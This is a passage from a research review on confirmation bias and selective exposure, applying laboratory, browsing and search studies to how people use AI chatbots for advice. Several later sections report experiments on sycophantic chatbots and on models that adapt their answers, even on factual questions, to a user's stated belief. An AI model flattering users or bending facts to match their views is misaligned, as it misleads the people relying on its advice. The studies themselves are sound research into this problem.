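Limits and costs, by contrast, increase the bias towards congenial information. In earlier experiments by Fischer's group, people who could take as many articles as they liked usually showed little or no bias, while people who could take only a few often showed a very large one (1.00, 1.65 and 2.22 in three of the conditions). On an issue linked to their values, however, people were biased even without a limit. Frey gave people fake IQ scores that fell short of their own predictions, then offered them further information. When the information was free, those with the biggest shortfalls slightly preferred uncongenial information (-0.25 and -0.18). When it cost something, they clearly preferred congenial information (0.64 and 0.62). People short of time, attention or money seem to spend it on material that supports their views. Some people may therefore skip a critique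 that takes three clicks or a long read, even though they would have looked at one that took little effort.

Frey also found that people turn to opposing information when a decision is clearly failing. Participants who learned that their decision had led to a small loss still preferred supporting information (0.72). After a moderate loss the preference had disappeared (-0.18), and after a large loss it had reversed (-0.72). They could still change their decision, so opposing information had become useful. The man in the example may start looking for objections after three months without an interview, but he will already have given up his salary.

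### Choosing one item at a time

In most of these experiments, people see every title before they choose, whereas a chatbot user reads an answer, thinks of another question, and reads the next answer. *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2001) tested whether choosing step by step makes a difference.

Researchers asked 36 students in Munich whether German health insurance should pay for alternative medicine, then offered them 16 one-page statements by experts, each with a two-sentence summary that made its position clear. Half the students saw all 16 summaries on one sheet and marked the statements they wanted to read. The others saw two summaries at a time, one for their view and one against, and read what they had chosen before seeing the next pair. On average, students with the full sheet chose 0.78 more supporting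 than opposing statements, while those who chose step by step chose 2.33 more. Hart and colleagues convert these differences to effect sizes of d = 0.40 and d = 1.25.

The students who chose step by step were more biased because they chose more supporting statements, on average 5.28 against 3.17 for the students with the full sheet. They did not avoid opposing statements, choosing 2.94 against 2.39, a difference that could be due to chance. If people search the same way in a chat, a user might read as many objections as before, but more arguments that support their view.

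Three more experiments looked for the cause. In the second, with 60 students, showing the summaries one by one increased the bias whether or not people read each statement before moving on. In the third, 17 students made half of their choices one by one and then received a sheet with those choices marked. They could see how lopsided their choices had been, but they were just as biased when they chose the rest from a list. This is discouraging for designs meant to correct bias by showing users a record of what they have read.

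In the fourth experiment, some students had to rate how credible and persuasive each statement was likely to be, and how competent its author seemed, before deciding whether to read it. Among students who chose statements one by one, those who rated them read 1.07 more supporting than opposing statements, compared with 3.07 more among those who didn't. Jonas and colleagues conclude that choosing one by one makes people compare each new item with their own decision, which strengthens their commitment to it, and that rating the items draws their attention back to the evidence. But the students who rated the statements read only 1.53 opposing ones, compared with 2.07 among those who didn't. They also read far fewer supporting ones, so their reading was more balanced mainly because they read less.

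Nearly all the students in these experiments favoured paying for alternative medicine, so the results describe one side of one German debate. The few on the other side showed a much weaker bias, and in two experiments they leaned towards the opposing statements. The title of a later paper by Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011), *The process of selective exposure: Why confirmatory information search weakens over time*, indicates that the bias may also fade as a search goes on. But Jonas and colleagues had seen no consistent trend from one round to the next.

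Applying these findings to chatbots is an inference, because the students in Munich did not use them. It could overstate how much opposition chatbot users see, since every round of the first experiment offered a clearly labeled opposing statement, while a chatbot user usually has to ask for one. But ordinary chatbot answers often include some opposition anyway, so the inference could also understate it.

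### Giving up money to avoid the other side

In most of these experiments, choosing agreeable articles costs participants no money. *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure* describes an experiment in which it meant a smaller possible prize. In September 2015, shortly after the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, 202 Americans said whether they supported it. They could then enter a draw for $10 by reading eight statements against their own view and answering a question about each, or a draw for $7 by doing the same with eight statements they agreed with. Overall, 63% chose the draw for $7, with similar rates among supporters of same-sex marriage (64%) and opponents (61%). When the experiment was repeated with 245 other people, 62% chose the smaller prize.

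Participants who declined to read the other side gave up very little money. They weren't told their odds of winning, but if about one in 200 won, the extra $3 was worth a cent and a half on average. The researchers also note that they had no control group choosing between two neutral texts, which would have shown how many people pick the smaller prize because they are careless or don't mind which they get. Still, anyone who cared only about the money would have chosen the $10 prize, and more than a third of participants did agree to read the other side for a chance at it.

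De keersmaecker and Schmid (2022), in *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time*, adapted the choice for a representative sample of 2,297 people in Spain. The topic was support for refugees from North Africa, and the prizes were €10 and €7. Overall, 58.6% gave up the larger prize for agreeable arguments, so the basic result held in another country, on another issue and with a much bigger sample. However, the earlier symmetry between the two sides did not hold. People who wanted more support for refugees chose the agreeable arguments 67.7% of the time, while opponents did so 48% of the time, which is close to chance.

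De keersmaecker and Schmid questioned the participants again five months later without having shown them any of the arguments. Opponents of more support who had chosen arguments for their own side now valued diversity less than opponents who had chosen the other side, even after adjusting for how much each had valued it at the start. Supporters showed no such difference. Opponents who avoid contrary information may come to value diversity even less over time, but they could also differ from other opponents in ways the survey didn't measure.

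A choice between two sides can't show whether people are drawn to one or repelled by the other, a limit De keersmaecker and Schmid acknowledge in their own experiment. The American researchers came closer to an answer by asking people what they expected from listening to the other side. People on both sides expected effort, frustration, and harm to their relationship with the person they disagreed with. Harm to the relationship may matter less with a chatbot, since arguing with it doesn't put a friendship or family tie at risk.

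People may also overestimate how unpleasant opposing views will be. Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, ran five studies with 2,455 people in total. Clinton voters felt less bad than they had expected when they watched Donald Trump's inaugural address and when they read statements by Trump voters. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the other party. Participants made this mistake because they underestimated how much of the content they would agree with. When the researchers corrected these expectations in the last two studies, selective exposure fell by 24% to 34%.

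This result suggests a simple way to encourage people to ask for criticism. If most users found the critique less annoying than they had expected, a line under the button saying so might persuade others to try it. But at least two thirds of the selective exposure remained after the correction. Political speeches also differ from criticism of one's own plans, and someone who expects to hate hearing that he can't afford to quit his job may be right.

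Psychologists disagree about why opposing views feel unpleasant. Minson and Dorison review three explanations. Opposing views may threaten people's self-image, or people may be reluctant to make the mental effort of considering them. People may also be naive realists, who mistakenly believe they see the world objectively, so anyone who disagrees looks ignorant or biased to them. Minson and Dorison find the best evidence for naive realism but think the question needs more systematic research. If they are right, a critique might annoy users more because it seems foolish than because it seems threatening, and clear evidence would help more than a soothing tone.

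### Publication bias, old samples and artificial menus

The average of 0.36 could be too high if researchers were more likely to publish studies that found an effect. Hart and colleagues plotted the results against study size and against the pattern expected by chance, and saw no sign of this. But reading such plots takes judgement, and 93% of the groups came from journal articles. Selective publication is common in psychology. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine* (Bartoš and Maier, 2024) included 605 psychology meta-analyses in a much larger survey and found that it distorted them more than those in medicine but less than those in economics.

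Selective publication may have affected this topic less than others, because the long dispute over selective exposure made failures to find a bias interesting enough to print. The average bias was larger in the seven groups from dissertations and theses (1.00) than in the journal articles (0.35), but slightly smaller in eight groups from other unpublished work (0.28). The average bias may be somewhat inflated, but only very large inflation could explain all of it, and the experiments with cash prizes found the bias again in much larger samples.

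The studies are old and their samples are narrow. The median publication year was 1981, 84% of the groups consisted of university students, and 95% came from North America or Germany. Relying on students may understate the bias, since the few groups that included other adults averaged 0.66, compared with 0.35 for student groups. Hart and colleagues think that older people may have firmer views and more practice at protecting them. No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced theirs, and Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026) still rely on it as the comprehensive meta-analysis in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*.

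In their own, newer experiments, Wimmer and colleagues published their plans before collecting data, used larger samples than most of the older studies, and asked participants about details of the material. Participants chose between stories and a factual text, all of which portrayed migrants favourably. In the first experiment, with 548 people, those with more negative attitudes to refugees were more likely to choose the factual text. The second, with 1,023 people, didn't confirm this, but the pattern held when the researchers combined the data from both. People may find opposing content easier to accept as plain information than as a story. If so, a table of job-search times would suit the reluctant man better than a cautionary tale about someone who quit too soon.

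The menus are harder to defend than the samples, because few people outside a laboratory choose from a list with equal numbers of articles for and against their view, each with a label that reveals its conclusion. *Gaffe Appeal*, a field experiment on election messages, calls the evidence that people prefer agreeable messages "notably mixed" and attributes this partly to such artificiality, but adds that observations of people in everyday life are hard to interpret for other reasons. However, the 43 groups that Hart and colleagues classed as field research had the same average as the laboratory groups, 0.36.

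Clear labels could increase or reduce the bias, because they help people who dislike disagreement avoid it but remind everyone else that another side exists. The searchers Leung and Urminsky studied, most of whom typed slanted questions without meaning to confirm anything, had no such reminder. People alone with a chatbot don't have one either, so their chance of reading an objection could be well below one in three even if they don't mind objections.

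## What people read and search for outside the laboratory

People can end up reading mostly agreeable material without turning down anything else. Someone whose friends have all left the same company will hear plenty of reasons to leave it just by talking to them. Psychologists call this de facto selectivity, and it was the explanation Freedman and Sears suggested in 1965. Laboratory experiments deliberately remove it by offering everyone the same balanced selection of material.

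The distinction affects what an AI assistant can achieve. If the man who wants to quit hears no objections only because nobody around him raises any, he has no particular reason to avoid an assistant that does.

Browsing records can show how lopsided everyday reading is. They are less useful for explaining why, because the pages people visit depend on both what was available and what they wanted to read.

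### How far news diets overlap

*(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (Guess, 2021) compares the browsing of Democrats and Republicans in 2015 and 2016. An NYU Center for Data Science article on an earlier version of the study describes the method. Participants agreed to install tracking software and answered a survey about their politics. Guess scored each website by the politics of the Facebook users who shared its content, then averaged the scores of the sites each person visited. Most people in both parties had averages near the middle because they mainly used sites such as CNN, MSN and Yahoo News.

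Democrats' and Republicans' average media diets overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by roughly 50% in 2016, a presidential election year, where 100% would mean identical diets. A small group of partisans produced a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites.

An average near the political middle doesn't prove that someone read opposing arguments, though, because reading only centrist sites could produce the same average as reading both sides. Site averages also combine politics with sport and weather, where readers have little reason to choose by political slant.

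Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, dealt with the second problem by using software to pick out political articles. Their data covered 136 million website visits by 7,775 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the UK and the US over three months of 2019. Liberals and conservatives differed more in their political reading than in their other news reading, and the difference grew when the researchers counted only visits of at least two minutes. One camp (left, centre or right) generally supplied 75% to 90% of the average person's political news. For many people that camp was presumably the centre. American conservatives came closest to an echo chamber, since many relied heavily on Fox News or sites further to the right.

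In *Partisan selective exposure in online news consumption*, Peterson, Goel and Iyengar tracked a national American sample during the 2016 campaign. They found two to three times as much partisan isolation as earlier studies had, although they call the level modest. Most of the outlets people visited differed little in slant, so a reader could favour a like-minded outlet and still see much the same coverage as everyone else.

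Most people also read very little political news. In Mangold and colleagues' data, news made up from 0.8% of website visits in the US to 2.7% in Spain, and at least half of the participants in every country never spent more than two minutes on a political article. Such people are avoiding politics in general more than opposing views. They may well use chatbots, though. According to the Network Science Institute's *How Americans Spend Their Time Online*, tools such as ChatGPT take up 2.9% of Americans' online time and news takes up 2.5%.

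The longest record of individual browsing comes from Hungary. In *Polarization of news diets over time*, Kmetty, Stefkovics and colleagues (2026) collected browsing data going back to January 2018 from 618 people, who donated activity logs that Google had already stored. Because the browsing had already happened, participants couldn't have changed it to impress the researchers. Party preference was only weakly associated with the slant of the outlets people read. Cramer's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.077 for news in general and 0.121 for political news.

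Kmetty and colleagues detected no increase in the separation between audiences during elections, the first weeks of the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine, even though the political share of people's news reading rose by 16.5 percentage points. They had expected elections and crises to push people towards their own side's outlets, and their data could have missed a small increase. Audiences became briefly less divided when the pandemic began, perhaps because frightened people wanted facts from any source. In laboratory studies, people also often chose the other side's material when it was useful to them, such as when they expected a debate.

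The Hungarian data also suggest that people's surroundings can expose them to views they disagree with as well as views they share. When opposition voters moved from general news to political news, their reading shifted towards the pro-government side and ended up closer to neutral. Kmetty and colleagues tentatively suggest that opposition voters keep encountering large pro-government and neutral sites because these sites dominate coverage of public affairs. But exposure to opposing views doesn't necessarily moderate people's attitudes. Kmetty and colleagues cite a tracking study by Tóth and others in which a more varied news diet was associated with stronger anti-immigrant attitudes.

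All these records have gaps. Only 16% of the Hungarians who began the donation process completed it, and the logs leave out news apps and private browsing. Mangold and colleagues could analyse only desktop and laptop browsing. If people read differently on their phones, the studies would not show it.

### Bad headlines about one's own party

An average over months or years can hide avoidance that comes and goes. In *Partisan temporal selective news avoidance*, Heseltine, Barnehl and Wojcieszak looked for such avoidance in more than 27 million web visits by 2,462 Americans during nine months of 2019. They trained software to detect from an article's title whether the article was negative towards Democrats or Republicans. This let them see what people read on days when the news was bad for their own party, and what people did right after opening a negative story about that party.

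*Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news* (Petrova, 2026) reports that on bad days for their own party, Democrats read as much news as usual but less about politics and economics. Republicans read slightly more news on such days, mainly because they turned to conservative outlets. Within a single browsing session, supporters of both parties tended to stop reading sooner after a negative story about their own side. After a negative story about the other side, they went on to read more political news and more negative stories.

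This is the clearest sign of avoidance in the browsing records, but part of the effect may be weariness with unpleasant news in general, since Democrats also stopped slightly sooner after stories that were bad for Republicans. Coverage throughout the 2019 period was more negative towards Republicans than towards Democrats, which may explain why the two parties reacted differently.

A chatbot user can leave as easily as someone reading the news. If the chatbot's first answer is that the man can't afford to quit, he may close the window. But he still needs to work out what to tell his wife, so he gives up more by leaving than a reader who drops an upsetting article.

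### What Google shows and what people open

To separate what people are shown from what they choose, researchers can compare the links a search engine displayed with the links people opened. Ronald Robertson and colleagues did this in a 2023 study in *Nature*. According to Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, 1,021 people agreed to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 American elections, and rated themselves on a seven-point scale from "strong Democrat" to "strong Republican". Stening (2023) reports in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* that the analysis covered 102,114 search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020.

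Google showed Democrats and Republicans much the same mix of sources. People's politics had only a small and inconsistent relationship with how many partisan or unreliable news sources appeared in their results. The relationship was more consistent for the results they opened, and clear for the websites they visited overall. The main exception, according to Scientific American's *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online*, was that people aged 65 and over saw slightly more right-leaning links, whatever their own politics.

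De facto selectivity can't explain this pattern by itself, because people with similar material available to them still chose along party lines. Consistent with this, Mangold and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives differed most in their political reading when they reached an article through a search engine or went straight to a news site, and least when they came through a web portal. A portal shows a mixture of stories to people who may have come to check their email, whereas people who search usually have something in mind already.

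People may open a familiar outlet more out of trust or habit than a wish to hear agreement. The study also measured the politics of sources rather than which side their articles supported on a particular question. Searches for "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad" could return different articles from the same newspapers. By this measure, both sets of results would appear equally balanced, even if one was about clean power and the other about radioactive waste.

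Google's users also had several links to choose from. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so users do most of their selecting when they word the question.

### How the wording of a search narrows its results

Leung and Urminsky found that in the weeks after the 2020 American election, searches for "Trump won" were more common relative to searches for "Biden won" in states where more people had voted Republican (a correlation of 0.53). This was the opening example for their 21 studies, which had 9,906 participants in total.

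Most searches were not slanted like this. When Leung and Urminsky asked people to write a search term on a set topic, the share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for future crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. Among the 73 most common Google searches about caffeine, 26% leaned one way. Slanted searches tend to match the searcher's beliefs, but because most searches aren't slanted, the correlations between beliefs and wording are modest.

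A slanted search can have a large effect on beliefs. In six experiments with 1,658 people, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned search terms, so that one person had to Google "Nuclear energy is good" and another "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed on every topic, by amounts ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. To check that the search terms alone weren't responsible, the researchers showed 251 other people identical results for caffeine under different search terms, and those people's beliefs did not differ.

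The effect can extend to behaviour. In a Dutch laboratory, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

These experiments use assigned search terms, so they show how a slanted search affects people who might not have chosen it themselves. Leung and Urminsky instead asked 751 people what they believed about caffeine and had them write their own search term. Half then searched with their own term, while the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people whose beliefs started one point apart ended up, on average, 0.64 points apart after using their own terms, compared with 0.55 points after the balanced search.

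The slant of people's own search terms therefore kept them only slightly closer to their old beliefs, accounting for about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7%. People mostly kept their earlier views for other reasons, such as what they already knew about caffeine, which a balanced search would not have removed. An AI tool that fixes slanted questions could do a good deal for the minority who ask them but change the average user only slightly.

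### What broader results changed

Leung and Urminsky then tried several remedies. Some relied on users to act, and others changed what the search engine or chatbot returned without telling them. Beliefs about age concerned how thinking abilities change as people get older, and higher scores meant more positive views.

| Remedy | Topic | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a second search | Caffeine | 130 | Earlier beliefs predicted final beliefs just as strongly |
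| Before searching, consider how the opposite search might have changed one's beliefs | Caffeine | 431 | The gap between people who searched for benefits and people who searched for risks was 0.87 points, against 1.67 without the question |
| Search engine returns results for both sides | Age | 770 | Average belief rose from 3.28 to 3.88 |
| Search engine alternates normal results with balanced ones | Caffeine | 193 | Average belief rose from 4.22 to 4.72 |
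| Chatbot gives a balanced answer | Age | 793 | Average belief rose from 3.40 to 3.98 |

The second search failed because people were free to search with the same slant as before, although an experiment with 130 people could easily miss a modest benefit. Simply giving someone more turns with a chatbot may fail in the same way.

The question about the opposite search worked better than Leung and Urminsky's summary suggests. They stress that it didn't eliminate the effect of slanted searches, but it cut the effect roughly in half and took the user a moment's thought. The comparison group got the same question after reporting their beliefs, when it could no longer influence their answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether the question would still help someone who has read the results but not yet made up his mind, such as a chatbot user who presses a critique button after the first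 answer.

The chatbot experiment is the most relevant to AI assistants. People typed a question about age and mental abilities, and a hidden instruction told ChatGPT either to give the most relevant and accurate answer or to give a balanced view with pros, cons and several perspectives. People didn't have to ask for balance, and both instructions limited the answer to about 250 words. The balanced answers left people with more positive beliefs, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

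In all four experiments that changed what the tool returned, people's ratings of usefulness and relevance did not differ significantly between the balanced version and the ordinary one. These included a further search-engine experiment on caffeine with 333 people. The results weaken the commercial argument against building challenges to users' beliefs into these tools, which assumes that users will resent them. However, people rated only a single answer and had no rival product to go back to. Somebody who uses an assistant every day might tire of hearing both sides of everything. Leung and Urminsky accept that broader results would be a nuisance for simple factual questions, such as the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower.

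The experiment also did not show whether the balanced answers made people's beliefs more accurate, because it did not compare those beliefs with the scientific evidence. Beliefs about age became more positive, presumably because people's own questions had tended to bring up decline. Where one side of a question is mostly misinformation, a broader search could make someone's beliefs less accurate if their original question would have avoided that misinformation.

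### Why the narrowness looks unintended

People don't seem to have worded their searches to keep opposing facts away. They rated a tool that brought those facts back as highly as the ordinary one, and they changed their minds when they used it. Asking them to think about the opposite search also changed their conclusions. People determined to avoid the other side should have disliked the tool and would have had little reason to respond to such a gentle hint. Few of them had said that they were looking for confirmation.

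A slanted question can also be sensible. Someone who has slept badly since he started drinking coffee has good reason to search for its risks, and he may not realize that he will get a list of risks whether or not coffee is bad for most people.

The topics studied limit how far this explanation applies. Most people have little invested in caffeine. The debate about President Biden's age suggested the topic for the experiments on age, but Leung and Urminsky left out his name to keep party loyalty from interfering. They expect broader search results to have less effect on people with strong views. The partisans in Heseltine and colleagues' study were invested in their topic, and they cut their reading short when the news turned against their party. The explanation may or may not apply to the man's resignation, depending on how committed to it he has become.

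In another survey, Leung and Urminsky asked 101 people about a "Search Broadly" button, which is similar to the critique button, and 84% said they would be interested in using it. But saying so took no effort, and the button can only help people who remember it when they type a slanted question. The people in the chatbot experiment benefited without having to remember anything.

### From search terms to prompts

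*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) was an early comparison of chatbots and web search. In two experiments, people asked more one-sided questions with a conversational search tool built on a language model than with conventional search. Their questions became even more one-sided when the tool expressed their own opinion. This could be the step-by-step effect that Jonas and colleagues saw in Munich. But the models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently to a slanted question.

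Software can sometimes make a slanted question more balanced before answering it. Leung and Urminsky noticed that the AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it didn't do this consistently, and when they tested it with 296 people, slanted questions about caffeine still led to slanted beliefs.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested how closely newer models follow the wording of a prompt. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics and ran each one ten times on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. Every prompt began with a personal belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and ended with a yes-or-no question. Some prompts asked the model to focus on evidence for the user's view, and others asked for evidence against it. The rest gave no such instruction,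 and their question either matched or contradicted the stated belief.

The design separates agreement with the user from the model's own position. For every prompt that expressed a belief, another expressed the opposite, so a model that always gave the same verdict would agree with the user half the time. Adas and colleagues found that models systematically adapted their answers to the prompt, even on questions of fact.

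The experiment is better evidence about the models than about how often ordinary users receive a biased answer, because it had no human users and few people state their belief and then demand a yes or no. Most slanted prompts are subtler, like the man's request for help explaining why quitting is right.

These models will often challenge a user who asks them to, but the instruction can also lead them away from the truth when the user is right. One of the test beliefs was that gravity makes objects fall towards Earth, which a model could challenge only by giving a wrong answer. Most people would notice that mistake, but a bad objection to a sound career plan is harder to spot.

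## Which AI people choose when they can choose

Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three chatbots, whereas people in the experiments on searches and prompts mostly used the tool they were given. Early in 2026, they asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person discussed it briefly with all three chatbots, labelled only as Models A, B and C, and then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to.

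Participants could choose among three chatbots. The sycophantic one agreed with users and supported their reasoning, the neutral one presented several perspectives, and the challenging one questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of participants (with a margin of error of about four points), compared with the third or so expected if people had picked at random. The paper's test statistic implies that the remaining 227 people split 125 to 102, so between a fifth and a quarter of all participants chose the challenging chatbot. The topic people brought made no significant difference to their choice, and they didn't simply favour the chatbot they had tried first.

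### Feeling understood

People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot said it gave the most objective advice more often than people said this of the sycophantic one.

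Most participants therefore don't seem to have mistaken agreement for better advice. The man who wants to quit his job might pick the agreeable chatbot because he felt understood when it described how miserable he is at work. A good friend could show the same understanding without telling him that he can afford to leave.

None of the three chatbots was designed to behave like that friend. Ibrahim and colleagues made the neutral one by having a second model remove validating or affirming language from its answers. The challenging one had the neutral chatbot's basic instructions, plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone, but removing affirmation may also have removed signs that the chatbot had understood the user. A chatbot that first acknowledged the man's misery and then asked about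 his savings might have done better than either the neutral or the challenging one.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that giving people a choice of styles does not reduce the preference for sycophancy. They add that users push chatbots towards validation in real conversations. They think options for users are unlikely to be enough on their own, and that prevention will depend mainly on how developers build the models. They leave open whether warnings, reflective prompts or disclosing each chatbot's style could change what people prefer.

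The conclusion is reasonable for the majority, but the same numbers also support offering options. If a company gave everybody an agreeable assistant, and its users then tried the alternatives and chose as these participants did, 45% would switch to a neutral or challenging one. Getting users to try the alternatives would be difficult, though. Participants had to sample every chatbot and then choose, with no default. Users of a real product have to find the setting first, and they have little reason to look for it if their current assistant seems fine.

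The experiment was also narrow. Each conversation lasted three turns, so people had time to get irritated with a chatbot but perhaps not to benefit from what it said. Every conversation was about personal advice, and people may want more sympathy with that than with checking a contract or a budget. The chatbots all ran on a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a newer model might disagree more tactfully.

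### Twelve conversations with an AI that disagrees

People might come to appreciate a challenging chatbot once they are used to it. Ibrahim and colleagues could check this in a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users were asked to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. The researchers chose topics that involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do harm there.

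People who used the challenging chatbot felt less understood than those who used the sycophantic one, found the conversations less helpful, felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to act on the advice. They also felt less certain of their own perspective, though that may be desirable when someone is planning something unwise. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic or neutral chatbot came to feel slightly more understood, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one.

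But people didn't abandon the challenging chatbot. Across the three chatbot groups, 15.7% of people failed to complete all 12 conversations, and this rate did not differ significantly between groups. The style of chatbot also didn't affect people's general emotional well-being.

Payment limits what we can learn from the dropout figures. Participants received about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for finishing, so even someone who disliked the chatbot had a reason to come back. A company's customers aren't paid to return and can switch to a competitor's chatbot. The study is good evidence that people can tolerate being challenged for three weeks, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would choose to be.

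People who used the sycophantic chatbot also became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points smaller than among people who used the neutral chatbot, a difference that appeared early and lasted. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), although they spent no less time with other people.

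Another experiment by the same researchers, with 592 people, suggests how an agreeable conversation might make people less likely to seek a second opinion. People discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. After the sycophantic chatbot, they felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26) and expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). Both effects are small, but if the man feels he has discussed his resignation enough, he has less reason to press a button for objections, even if he wouldn't mind reading them.

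### Liking an AI and going back to it

Other experiments assigned people an AI and asked what they thought of it. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. People who talked to a sycophantic AI rated its answers 9% higher in quality than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

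These figures need careful interpretation because the other AI was the harsh one that Tappin objected to, which was told to condemn what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral AI because they had found that people often took neutral answers as tacit approval, which would have made the comparison less clear.

The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but the gap was surprisingly small. An advantage of 0.61 points, or 13%, implies that people with the disapproving AI still averaged about 4.7 on the seven-point scale for using it again. That is above the midpoint, even though the AI had spent eight turns telling them that they had behaved badly. They may have found it useful despite the verdict, or people may readily say they would use an AI again because saying so commits them to little.

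Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, studied less personal disagreement. A representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes talking with GPT-5 about a public issue, such as higher taxes for the rich or the use of animals in research. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

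In a study by Eder and colleagues, people found the AI more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying when it shared their opinion. The effects were modest: for each standard deviation by which someone's opinion was closer to the AI's, their trust rose by about 0.22 standard deviations and their satisfaction by about 0.16. Matching the AI's personality to the user's did not help in the same way, and introverts rated the introverted AI lower than extroverts did. The researchers describe their results as a preference for interacting with AI that agrees, but each participant met only one AI and could not choose another.

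Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them, rating the AI as more persuasive when it agreed with them even though their opinions shifted more when it disagreed. Some of that shift might have happened without the AI, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. When the AI is on the opposite side, this looks like persuasion. The study had no group that answered twice without talking to an AI, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from this tendency. But on average, people moved about 0.2 points towards whichever side the AI had taken, so the conversations probably had some effect.

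People might make better decisions with an AI they enjoy less. A company that judges a challenging assistant only by asking users how much they enjoyed it could therefore reject a version that would have helped them.

None of these experiments observed people deciding in their own time, week after week, whether to go back to an AI that argues with them. Eder and colleagues measured how much people liked an assistant, and Cheng and colleagues also measured whether people intended to use it again. Ibrahim's 500 participants chose once which chatbot they would rather keep talking to, with nothing else at stake. The three-week study followed repeated use, but the researchers chose the chatbot and paid people to return.

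The distinction matters for the commercial argument against AI that challenges users. Someone may enjoy a flattering chatbot in a five-minute test but tire of it within a month, or respect a critical one but never open it. Even in the short run, people don't always prefer sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found slightly lower demand for a more sycophantic chatbot.

People may also judge chatbots differently when they can compare them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, each participant saw only one AI, and participants called the sycophantic one objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. In Ibrahim's experiment, where everybody tried all three chatbots, objectivity was a reason that distinguished people who picked the challenging chatbot from those who picked another. This comparison between studies is loose, but it suggests that showing users an agreeable answer and a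 critical one side by side might help some of them notice what the agreeable one lacks, though they wouldn't necessarily choose the critical one.

### Even-handed questions, agreeable choices

In everyday use, people seldom choose between chatbots. They type a question, and its wording is the main evidence of what they want to hear. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo*, a project of three studies on political conversations with ChatGPT, shows that people's apparent preference for their own side can differ considerably between typed questions and menu choices.

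The first study examined the prompts that two groups, of 508 and 533 people, wrote to ChatGPT. It found limited evidence that people sought agreement and no evidence that they avoided disagreement. In the third study, 495 people saw previews of ChatGPT's answers and selected which arguments they wanted. They chose more arguments that agreed with their views than ones that didn't.

One likely reason for the difference is that most typed questions are neutral, as Leung and Urminsky found with search terms. A reader can't tell from "What are the effects of immigration on wages?" which answer the writer hopes for. When the same person chooses between two arguments, every choice favors one side, so even a mild preference shows.

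A menu also makes it easier to avoid opposing arguments deliberately. Someone writing a question may not be able to think of a good argument against their own view, so they can't choose to avoid it. Once a preview shows them the argument, they can skip it without effort. This also makes prompts a weak test of avoidance, since hardly anyone needs to type "leave out the objections" when they can just not ask for any.

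These explanations are tentative because the studies involved different people and different tasks. If they are right, a critique button resembles the menu more than the blank prompt. Like the clear labels in the older experiments, it could help some people avoid the opposing side and remind others that an opposing side exists. Only an experiment with an actual button could show which effect is larger.

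Some people deliberately word their questions neutrally. *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation* (Bruns, 2026) describes research that Evelyn Jonas presented at a conference in Cape Town. About 50 German users who were sceptical of nuclear power watched a video in favour of it, which left them angry and alarmed. The researchers then observed them look for more information with ChatGPT and any other tools they liked, and interviewed them afterwards.

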